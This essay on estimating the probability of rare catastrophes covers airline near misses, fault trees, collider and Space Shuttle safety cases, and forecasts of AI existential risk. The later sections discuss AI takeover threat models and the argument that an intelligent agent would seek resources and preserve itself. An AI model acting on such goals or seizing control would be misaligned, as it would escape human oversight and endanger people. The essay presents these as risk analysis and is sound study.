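Tinsley writes that near misses come before many, perhaps most, man-made disasters, and that organisations often fail to learn from them. But any particular near miss may still be a weak warning. If a refinery has ten near misses a year and an explosion every 50 years, near misses will come before almost every explosion, but only about one near miss in 500 will be the last before an explosion. Looking back only from disasters, like reading only accident reports, leaves out the near misses that no disaster followed.

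To find out whether organisations learn, researchers need to see what happens after incidents that did not end in disaster. Haunschild and Sullivan analysed 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 US airlines from 1983 to 1997. They sorted the causes into 23 categories, including pilot error and poor maintenance, and measured how varied each airline's causes had been over the previous three years. They compared that variety with the airline's later rate of accidents and incidents, allowing for its size, age, profits and number of earlier events.

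Airlines whose accidents and incidents had more varied causes had fewer of them afterwards. An increase of one standard deviation in variety across events went with about 1.66 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of 4.07. Haunschild and Sullivan think that varied causes force managers to look beyond the last person who made a mistake. At one airline, a pilot took off without removing ice from the plane, and a maintenance crew forgot to replace the covers on an engine drive. The two accidents seemed unrelated until the airline realised that pressure to leave on time had contributed to both.

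The same evidence shows that the learning was limited. Past trouble from a particular cause made an airline less likely to have it again only when that cause had acted alone. More varied past events had no measurable benefit for the large major airlines, which already had the lowest rates and seemed to learn from the industry as a whole. The variety of an airline's past events is also hard to separate from their number, because the two had a correlation of 0.82. Haunschild and Sullivan controlled for the number, but their study was not an experiment, and airlines that investigate more thoroughly may find more kinds of causes.

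A later study by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, examined whether airlines learn from near misses in particular. Airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines, but after near misses only when the danger was obvious, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016). Madsen told the newspaper that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry does, but might be overlooking those that seem harmless.

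Investigating an incident doesn't ensure that anything changes. In *The gift of failure*, Carroll and Fahlbruch (2011) reviewed more than a decade of work on analysing incidents and concluded that it had only partly fulfilled its promise. They pointed to the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, whose causes resembled those of the *Challenger* disaster in 1986. They also described a hospital where separate groups chose their remedies before the official investigation began. Even if an organisation acts on a finding, it may not know for years whether the remedy worked, because the disaster it is meant to prevent was already rare.

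The number of recorded near misses also depends on whether people recognise and report them. A near miss is easier to ignore than an accident, which is hard to conceal. When the US aviation regulator introduced a computerised surveillance system in 1984, the number of reported incidents rose substantially. An analyst could have mistaken that rise for a sudden increase in the danger of flying, and could make the same mistake with reports of AI incidents.

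Mistaking a fall in reporting for a fall in risk may be worse than the opposite mistake. A study of anomalies on uncrewed NASA missions from 1989 to 2010, described by Design World, found that people recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency. If an organisation starts to care less about safety, its true risk may rise while its count of near misses falls. An analyst using precursor analysis would then conclude that safety had improved, unless they knew that reporting had changed.

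## How far can a very small calculated probability be trusted?

Precursor analysis relies on counting near misses, so when a hazard has produced none, analysts have to calculate its probability entirely from parts. For a machine, they usually draw a fault tree, a method that, according to NASA (2018), engineers at Boeing and Bell Labs developed around 1960 for nuclear-weapon launch systems. For a hazard that may not exist, such as a strangelet, they argue from physics. Either method can give a probability far too small for any historical record to confirm.

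### What the product leaves out

Multiplying the failure chances of separate parts gives too low a figure if one cause can disable them all, such as a design flaw that might affect all three safety devices on a bomb. The Space Shuttle's four main computers were identical and ran the same program, so an error in the program could have affected all of them. A fifth, independent computer could control the descent if more than two of the four failed.

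A fault tree includes only the pathways that someone thought of, and leaving one out amounts to giving it a probability of zero. The 1975 reactor safety study that Kaplan and Garrick defended predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett compared this with the world's record up to 2012, which was three such accidents in 15,080 reactor-years, or about one per 5,000 reactor-years.

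Three accidents are weak evidence against the prediction, since at the predicted rate there was about a 4% chance of three or more. The study also covered American reactors, and Chernobyl's was a Soviet design. The causes of the accidents are stronger evidence. At Three Mile Island, operators lacked the instruments to diagnose the problem, and at Chernobyl they took actions that made things worse. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the 1975 study had left out the first problem, and the second was beyond the scope of any risk analysis at the time. Only Fukushima followed a pathway that analysts already knew about.

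### Adding the chance of a flaw

Analysts can try to find the missing pathways, but they can't be sure that they have found them all. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed putting that doubt into the estimate. They pointed out that a calculated probability is the chance of catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the total risk is

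P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a safety report calculates that the risk of a catastrophe is one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw contributes a risk of one in a million, and the possibility that the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, the report's argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

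With the same two doubts, a calculated risk of 1 in 10,000 would rise by only about 1%, and a calculated risk of one in a million would double. Below that, the calculated figure hardly affects the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. Someone with these doubts would still put the risk at one in a million. Even a proof that the disaster is impossible would leave the second term unchanged.

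If a report calculates a risk of one in a billion, a flaw in it could mean that the true risk is lower, but only by one in a billion at most. The true risk could be higher by far more than that, so allowing for a flaw tends to raise the estimate. If the calculated risk were close to certainty, the same reasoning would lower the estimate.

### How often do scientific arguments fail?

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, any of which can be wrong. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was incomplete because nobody yet knew about radioactive decay. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had an adequate theory, but their model ignored the reactions of one form of lithium. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA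 lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

"Probing the Improbable" estimates how common flaws are, starting with retractions. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 of the papers in a large medical database. A statistical model suggests that the figure would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The paper also cites hospital studies in which staff got the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, and a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

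These figures don't measure how often safety reports reach the wrong conclusion. That rate could be lower, because most of the journal errors were slips in rounding or copying, and physicists checking whether an experiment could destroy the Earth have more time than a nurse on a ward. But many flawed papers are never retracted, so retraction counts miss them. The evidence makes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw believable for an ordinary argument, but it doesn't support a claim that the chance is one in a billion.

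### The collider reports

Jaffe and colleagues' argument from the survival of the Moon has a weak point, because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would be moving fast, which makes it less likely to react with ordinary matter. Head-on collisions in a machine could produce slower ones. Dar, De Rujula and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets from these collisions, and some would end up inside new stars and destroy them. The team used the observed rate of exploding stars to calculate that the risk from RHIC was below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

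Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%. The chance of disaster is lower than that, because the Earth would probably be safe even if the argument were wrong. But if the chance of disaster given an error were above about 1 in 1.5 million, the risk from errors would exceed the calculated limit.

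The safety papers contained mistakes, more in their conclusions than in their physics. Dar and colleagues wrote that their result made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that the result did not show this. At 2 in a billion a year, the chance of destroying the Earth over that time would be about 63%. In the first version of their paper, Jaffe and colleagues described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but they removed the phrase after Kent objected.

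Ord and colleagues add a third flaw. The RHIC safety case didn't account for survivorship until Tegmark and Bostrom corrected it, five years after the collider started running. If Thomas is right that survival is ordinary evidence, that correction wasn't needed. Experts can therefore disagree about whether an argument was flawed even after examining it closely.

For the LHC, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable risk. Suppose, as an illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, that allows a risk of about 1 in 6.5 million of a disaster that kills everyone. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low and called for further analysis, though they expected the LHC to go ahead without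 it.

### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle allows a better test of such estimates than the colliders, because it flew often enough for failures to occur. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of *Challenger*, found in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

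The managers' figure didn't come from a fault tree. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* explains that NASA had given up risk analysis after early estimates of the Apollo programme's risk were disturbingly high. NASA argued in one document that because the Shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, and that great care might get the failure rate below 1 in 100.

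NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. The table shows how well different estimates of the risk fit that record, assuming the risk was the same on every flight.

| Risk per flight | Chance of two or more losses | Chance of two or fewer losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1.1 million | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | almost 100% |
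| 1 in 100 | 39% | 85% |
| 1 in 35 | 90% | 26% |
| 1 in 12 | almost 100% | 0.07% |

Two losses are enough to refute the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. Even the first was strong evidence against it, since that estimate implied only a 1 in 4,000 chance of losing a Shuttle in the first 25 flights. But two losses are too few to show whether the engineers' 1 in 100 was more accurate than the 1 in 35 that one contractor calculated in 1983, because the 95% interval, from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19, includes both.

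The record also can't show how the risk changed. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used what NASA had learned in 30 years of flying to recalculate the risk at earlier dates. The recalculated risk was 1 in 12 for the first flight and barely improved over the first 25. It then changed in steps, mostly when an accident exposed a problem, and fell almost tenfold overall. The table rules out a 1 in 12 risk on all 135 flights, but not on the first 25, which would still have had a 37% chance of no more than one loss. The 1 in 12 figure comes from a model, and the flights provide little evidence to check it.

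Before each shuttle accident, NASA knew of problems with the part that failed. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed *Challenger*'s booster rockets, in one case by a third of the ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode, so any erosion meant that something was wrong. NASA's formula for predicting the damage was also poor, as some of the measurements it was based on were twice the predicted value. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that just before *Challenger*'s last flight, the true risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have found at the time.

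Under Ord and colleagues' formula, even someone who mostly believed the managers would have calculated a much higher risk than they did. If that person had given the managers' figure a 90% chance of being right and the engineers' figure 10%, the total risk would have been about 1 in 1,000. This is a hundred times the managers' estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the managers were wrong. After one loss in 25 flights, the probability that the managers were right would have fallen from 90% to about 1%.

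### Is the risk given a flaw just a guess?

In the Shuttle example, the engineers supplied a figure to use if the managers were wrong, but nobody has such a figure for colliders. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea how likely disaster would be if the safety argument failed. The total risk therefore depends largely on a guess. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, guessing 1 in 10 gives a total risk of about 1 in 10,000, while guessing one in a billion leaves the report's estimate of one in a billion unchanged. Someone who wants to stop an experiment can choose the higher guess, and could do the same for almost any activity.

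Ord and colleagues discuss the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, but nobody can prove that not dropping it won't either. The two risks cancel because there is no plausible way for either choice to cause a catastrophe. This reasoning doesn't apply to strangelets, since physicists had proposed a way for a collider to make them and nobody had proposed a way for leaving the collider off to cause a similar disaster.

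A related objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if a tiny probability of a large enough disaster is a reason to stop, anyone can block anything by describing a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that this has little bearing on AI, because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. Ord and colleagues' correction also matters much less for such claims. A small chance of a flaw in the calculation might change a risk of 10% to 10.001%.

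They also apply their argument to itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should accept the report's figure of one in a billion. If the estimate is one in a million in the 10% case where they are right, the overall estimate is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure. But this calculation assumes the one-in-a-million figure, so it doesn't resolve the objection that the figure depends on a guess.

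A failed safety argument leaves someone roughly where they started, so a better estimate of the risk if the argument is wrong is what they would have believed without it. Comparable claims can inform this prior. Benjamin and colleagues collected such claims for complex machines. Across 19 families of rockets, 28% of the first few launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches. The researchers suggest that the true risk of a new system is typically about five times the calculated risk, and up to ten times if its builders are under extreme time pressure. A new spacecraft with a calculated risk of 1 in 500 would then typically have a true risk of about 1 in 100.

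This multiplier comes from machines whose failures people have seen, with risks mostly between 1 in 2 and 1 in 20,000. Applied to a calculated risk of one in a billion, it would give 1 in 200 million, but the data don't show that it holds for risks that small. Lottery organisers can rely on chances below one in a million because they know the mechanism exactly and can check it against millions of tickets. There is no such record for checking the chance that an experiment will destroy the world. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos studied whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and found convincing physical reasons why it couldn't. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said later that the calculated risk had been slightly under three in a million. Kent found no basis for the number in the analysis, and Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested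 that Compton had made it up.

Natural experiments can put an upper limit on the risk even if the main theory is wrong. The cosmic-ray arguments are meant to do this, but they rely on some theoretical assumptions of their own. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* lists several that might fail, including those about how fast the strangelets would move and whether they would survive collisions. Jaffe and colleagues' revised limits for ten years of operation range from 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on such assumptions.

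A safety case can also rest on several arguments, so that one still holds if another fails. Mangano and Steven Giddings took this approach to the fear that the LHC might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They argued first that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once. If it didn't, it should keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If it were both stable and neutral, either it would grow too slowly to matter, or similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

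If three arguments each had an independent 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, all three would fail together one time in a million. But if there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single mistake about physics undermined all three, the chance of all three failing would be about 1 in 1,000. The bomb's safety devices had the same problem. Kent warned of it for RHIC, where a surprise in the theory could also invalidate the limits from cosmic rays.

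Kent thought that more theoretical work, and perhaps cautious early experiments to test the new physics, could almost certainly have greatly lowered the upper limits on RHIC's risk. Ord and colleagues recommend that separate groups repeat the calculations, and that one team try to show that the experiment is dangerous while another assesses it neutrally. They also suggest checking whether a model correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents. The Shuttle managers' estimate would have failed that check before the *Challenger* disaster, because parts that were supposed to be safe kept coming back damaged.

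## What do past technologies and extinctions imply about AI catastrophe?

Engineers can judge a new rocket by the failures of earlier ones. But there are no AI catastrophes on record, so forecasters base their estimates on other kinds of events, such as the arrival of feared inventions or of new species. The estimated chance of catastrophe can be far below 1% or above 50%, depending on which events they choose.

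### Five substitutes for a missing record

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) may be the fullest attempt of this kind. Its main question is how likely superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people at most kinds of thinking, is to cause human extinction by 2070. The table shows the average estimate from each class of past cases for the first 50 years after such AI exists.

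| Past cases | What Freitas-Groff estimated | Average for 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| New species with greater abilities | Share of other species that die out | 6.7% |
| Feared inventions | Chance of extinction per invention, given none so far | 3.9% |
| Cars, drugs and other products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| AI systems to date | Chance of 8 billion deaths, extrapolated from recorded incidents | 0.07% |
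| Known extinction threats | Chance of extinction from asteroids, biological attacks and others | 0.005% |

The highest average is more than 1,000 times the lowest. Freitas-Groff considers the products and the existing AI systems the least informative. About 58% of car models have a recall within 50 years, but a faulty seat belt endangers only the people in the car. A country that cares more about safety will also recall more cars, which makes its products look worse. For AI systems, none of the curves Freitas-Groff fitted to past deaths passed a test of fit. The known threats probably give too low a figure, because killing everyone by accident is hard, and an AI system that pursued goals might kill everyone more easily.

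The averaging method also matters. Across all the classes, the ordinary (arithmetic) average is 3.75% and the geometric average is 0.03%, less than a hundredth as much. For example, the arithmetic average of 10% and 1 in 100,000 is about 5%, while the geometric average, which multiplies the two odds and takes the square root, is about 0.1%. The arithmetic average is right for someone who thinks one of the two estimates is correct but can't tell which. The geometric average makes more sense for several rough measurements of the same quantity, but car recalls and asteroid strikes don't measure the same quantity. However, the arithmetic average depends almost entirely on the highest estimates, so one badly chosen class can determine the answer.

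Freitas-Groff concludes that the chance of extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the reference classes. A single comparison can give an estimate near either end of that range. At the high end, 67% of the genera of large animals died out after humans arrived, and dividing that by four, because humans are one of four living genera of great apes, gives about 1 in 6. At the low end, the estimated chance that a biological attack in wartime kills everyone is about 1 in 11,000.

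Existential risk includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so Freitas-Groff also estimated how much of humanity's resources AI might control. These estimates used comparisons such as the share of land that humans use and the share of the economy that governments spend, and they ranged from 5% to 60%. People might still decide what the AI does with those resources, so the estimates are not probabilities of disaster. Freitas-Groff expects the existential risk to fall between the two sets of figures.

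### Counting feared inventions

AI seems to fit most naturally in the class of inventions that people have feared. No invention has yet caused human extinction. With the Jeffreys prior, the estimated chance that the next feared invention will do so is 0.5/(n + 1), where n is the number of past feared inventions. This is about 6% for 7 inventions and 0.6% for 80.

Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those that an observer at the time might reasonably have feared would end humanity. One count included all of them. Another counted categories, so an invention that merely replaced an earlier one didn't add to the total. A third estimate took the share of today's emerging technologies that come with plausible claims of extinction risk, and assumed the same share of past inventions would have looked threatening. The numbers of inventions below follow from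 these estimates.

| Way of counting | Feared inventions | Jeffreys estimate | Chance per invention at which survival would be a 1-in-100 event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every invention | about 81 | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Categories | about 9 | 5.0% | 40% |
| Share of today's technologies | about 7 | 6.3% | 49% |

Because there are no extinctions to count, the estimate depends only on the prior and the number of inventions. Counting ten times as many inventions makes the estimate about a tenth as high. The choice of prior matters less, because using Laplace's rule would roughly double the figures.

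The right number of inventions to count depends on whether their risks were independent. Suppose every feared invention had a 6.25% chance of killing everyone. If the risks from 80 inventions were independent, humanity would have had only about a 0.6% chance of surviving them all, so its survival would be strong evidence against the 6.25% figure. But if the 80 belong to seven groups, and the inventions in each group are either all safe or all deadly, the chance of survival is 64%. For example, an improved version of a safe explosive adds to the count but provides little new evidence.

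Forecasters also have to decide which group of inventions AI belongs to. If advanced AI is one more computer program, many safe programs came before it. If it works in a way that no earlier invention did, what matters is how often the first member of a new group is deadly, and the smaller counts are the better guide.

Freitas-Groff suggests treating the results as an upper bound. The Jeffreys prior has an average of 50%, so before any evidence it gives the first feared invention an even chance of killing everyone, which few people would have accepted for gunpowder. A prior with a lower average would lower all the estimates, most of all for the short lists, which have less evidence to outweigh it.

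### Fears that proved false

People who doubt that AI is dangerous often point out that earlier predictions of doom were wrong. The first atomic bomb didn't ignite the atmosphere, and colliders haven't turned the Earth into strangelets. As with AI, the technology was new, experts took the fears seriously enough to investigate them, and the fears were based on theory because nobody had seen such a disaster.

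The physicists at Los Alamos could calculate why a nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, but nobody has a comparable calculation for AI. AI may also help to build its successors, which a bomb can't do. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading AI researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the researchers at leading companies that this automation would lead to explosive growth.

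Lists of failed predictions are also biased by how people compile them. Like studies of revolutions that leave out countries without one, these lists select cases by their outcome. Nobody would be left to add a correct prediction of human extinction, although, as Thomas argued, survival is still evidence. The lists also tend to leave out warnings that people acted on. In the 1970s, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit them. When people act on a warning, the absence of a disaster doesn't show that the warning was wrong.

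Other fears could still come true. Nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 years, so it is too early to call the fear of them false. Freitas-Groff's counts partly reflect this problem. About 91 feared inventions have existed for at least ten years without causing extinction, but only about 81 have done so for at least 50.

Even a complete list of failed predictions would prove less than people sometimes claim. If a smoke alarm goes off every night without a fire, tonight's alarm is poor evidence of one, but the false alarms don't make a fire less likely than it would be on a silent night. Similarly, failed predictions give us good reason not to treat alarm about AI as evidence of danger, but they don't show whether the particular arguments for that danger are correct.

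### Humans and other species

People who worry about AI often point to what humans did to other animals. Nick Bostrom has argued that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that humanity's fate could come to depend on a superintelligent machine in the same way. In both cases, the newcomer is more intelligent than the species already there. Another common argument about AI is that an intelligent agent will seek resources and try to preserve itself whatever its final goals are. This argument should apply to animals too, so the history of species is a partial test of it.

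The comparison could be too pessimistic, because people design and train AI systems, whereas gorillas had no influence over how humans evolved. It could also be too optimistic, because AI might be able to redesign itself, and no species has been able to redesign its own brain. Humans wiped out other animals mainly by hunting them, taking over their habitats and spreading disease, and AI might have no reason to do any of these. Freitas-Groff replies that all three are ways of expanding without regard for other species, which AI might do in some other form.

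The main problem with this example is that people chose it because of how it ended. Humans are the only primates known to have caused widespread extinctions. Freitas-Groff cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. The table shows how including the less destructive newcomers changes the answer.

| Newcomer | Share of other species that die out |
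|---|---|
| Humans | 50% of large animals |
| An average great ape species (8 in all) | 6.3% of large animals |
| An average primate species (about 450 in all) | 0.1% of large animals |
| A predatory mammal brought to an island | 0.6% of birds |
| A plant-eating mammal brought to an island | 0% of birds |

The first three rows rest on the same extinctions, which, like the two atomic bombs of 1945, are not independent events. Many species died out, but they are evidence about a single arrival. The result also depends on which species are counted. On current trends, about 16% of all mammal species will die out within a century, far less than the 50% for large animals. It isn't obvious whether humans facing AI would be more like large animals such as mammoths or small ones such as rats.

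Researchers disagree about how much *Homo sapiens* and the climate each contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance, which makes other human species a less useful comparison, even though they might seem a closer match. In any case, choosing a row of the table requires knowing whether AI would gain as large an advantage over people as people gained over other animals, which is much of what the comparison was supposed to show. The history of species shows that a more capable newcomer can destroy others without intending to, but it is little help in estimating how often this happens.

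Critics of such exercises call them "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps citing its favourite comparison. Freitas-Groff answers that some comparisons are better than others, and that it helps to know which ones a high or low estimate depends on. Someone who thinks the risk is above 10%, for example, probably relies heavily on the species comparison or on arguments specific to AI, because the other averages are all below 4%.

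### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should give no weight to any of these estimates. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic using past cases, a theory or personal judgment, but Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for AI.

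Past cases give good estimates for car insurance, where changing the reference class might alter the estimate by 20%. But Narayanan and Kapoor think that animal extinctions and past industrial change provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can work out from physics how often large ones occur and how much damage they would do. The future of AI, however, depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and nobody has a reliable model of either.

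The remaining way to estimate the risk is to rely on people's judgment, which varies widely. In 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on particular risks and others were *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on short-term questions. They spent months trying to persuade one another. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the written explanations and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer, such as an AI that cools the planet to make computers run faster.

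Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring forecasters on their past predictions can't detect inflated forecasts of rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event they predict, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reports them exactly. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster got the better score under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. So many are needed because only one event in 100 has a true probability below 1%, and exaggerating the probability of those events barely worsens the score.

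This conclusion depends on the example's set-up. The two forecasters predict different events, most of them not rare, so luck on the ordinary events hides the difference. If both predicted the same rare events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%, about 1,000 forecasts would be enough under the first scoring rule. The rule of three is an even simpler check. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none happens, the forecasts were probably too high.

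So people can detect inflated forecasts if they have several hundred similar events that resolve soon enough, but they have no such events for human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also object, correctly, that predicting elections well doesn't show any skill at predicting AI takeover.

They suspect that most errors are overestimates. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They also mention reasons to expect underestimates, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom. They think governments should reject limits on AI development and choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

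### The case for giving numbers anyway

Forecasts are harder to check when they use words instead of numbers. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who identified superforecasters, thinks a phrase like "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80% (Harvard Kennedy School, *How should policymakers use forecasting*). He also thinks eminent experts avoid numbers partly because being right would gain them little and being wrong could damage their reputations. In September 2026, Paul Christiano wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Like Anthropic's "very unlikely", that phrase is hard to compare with a 1% ceiling.

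Defenders of explicit forecasts add that every policy implies some estimate. When Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, they are also making a forecast, but readers can't tell how large an increase they expect. A commenter on their essay asked why policies must work if the risk is negligible but need not work if it is high.

Numbers also make it easier to see opinions change. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined estimate of the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine by the end of 2022 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. News articles from those weeks contained confident predictions both that Russia would invade and that it wouldn't. This is good evidence for using forecasts in a crisis, but weaker evidence for using them to estimate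 the risk of extinction from AI, because forecasters had troop movements to watch and many earlier crises to learn from.

Another commenter pointed out that AI has no clear baseline in which nobody takes precautions, a problem neither side has solved. We can define the chance of an asteroid strike by assuming nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, but companies try to make AI systems controllable simply to sell them. Two forecasters who agree about how dangerous AI is may therefore give different numbers because they expect different precautions.

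A rough estimate of the risk is still enough for some decisions, as it is when deciding whether to build a barrier. If a disaster would cost 10,000 times as much as a safety measure that halves its risk, the measure is worth adopting when the risk is above 0.02%. The median superforecaster and the median AI expert of 2022 both put the risk higher than that, so both should support the measure. If the disaster would cost only 100 times as much, the risk would have to be above 2%, and the two would disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning matters most in this second case, because the decision depends on which group a government believes.

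They do see a role for forecasts of AI's progress and economic effects, because people can check these within a few years. Narayanan co-wrote Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which introduced a panel of 339 experts who make such forecasts every month. The experts' median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, and AI did so in 2026.

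### What forecasters expect now

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has since checked 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against what happened. According to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

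This is not a strong reason to trust the experts' higher estimates of extinction risk, because the two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions, including those on climate and weapons. People with better short-term scores didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. A forecaster who was wrong about how quickly AI would improve at mathematics could still be right that it won't kill everyone.

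The same institute now runs the expert panel, which made its latest risk forecasts in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. Experts answered for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

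| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Faster progress multiplies the risk by about 12 through 2030 and by five over the century. Both optimists and pessimists explained that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. Some of those with lower estimates expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before a catastrophe. With rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk of a catastrophe on this scale to AI.

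These figures are far below those behind the AI Futures Project's proposal. A company that stayed at the proposed ceiling of 1% a month would create a risk of about 11% in a year, slightly more than the median expert expects from all AI by 2100, even with rapid progress. Part of the gap may come from different definitions, since an AI takeover might leave most people alive. But definitions could explain the whole gap only if the experts think a takeover without mass deaths is much more likely than one with them.

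Survey estimates vary partly because surveys define catastrophe differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm above 5% for every kind, even if society took practical steps to reduce the dangers. For 2025 to 2030 on the current path, they rated dangerous AI capabilities highest, at 21.5%. But according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), the survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify if its losses exceeded $100 billion.

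The panel also judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic. These risks overlap, since one cyberattack could fall under several headings. Treating them as independent would put the chance of at least one catastrophe above 85%, but it would count the same disaster more than once.

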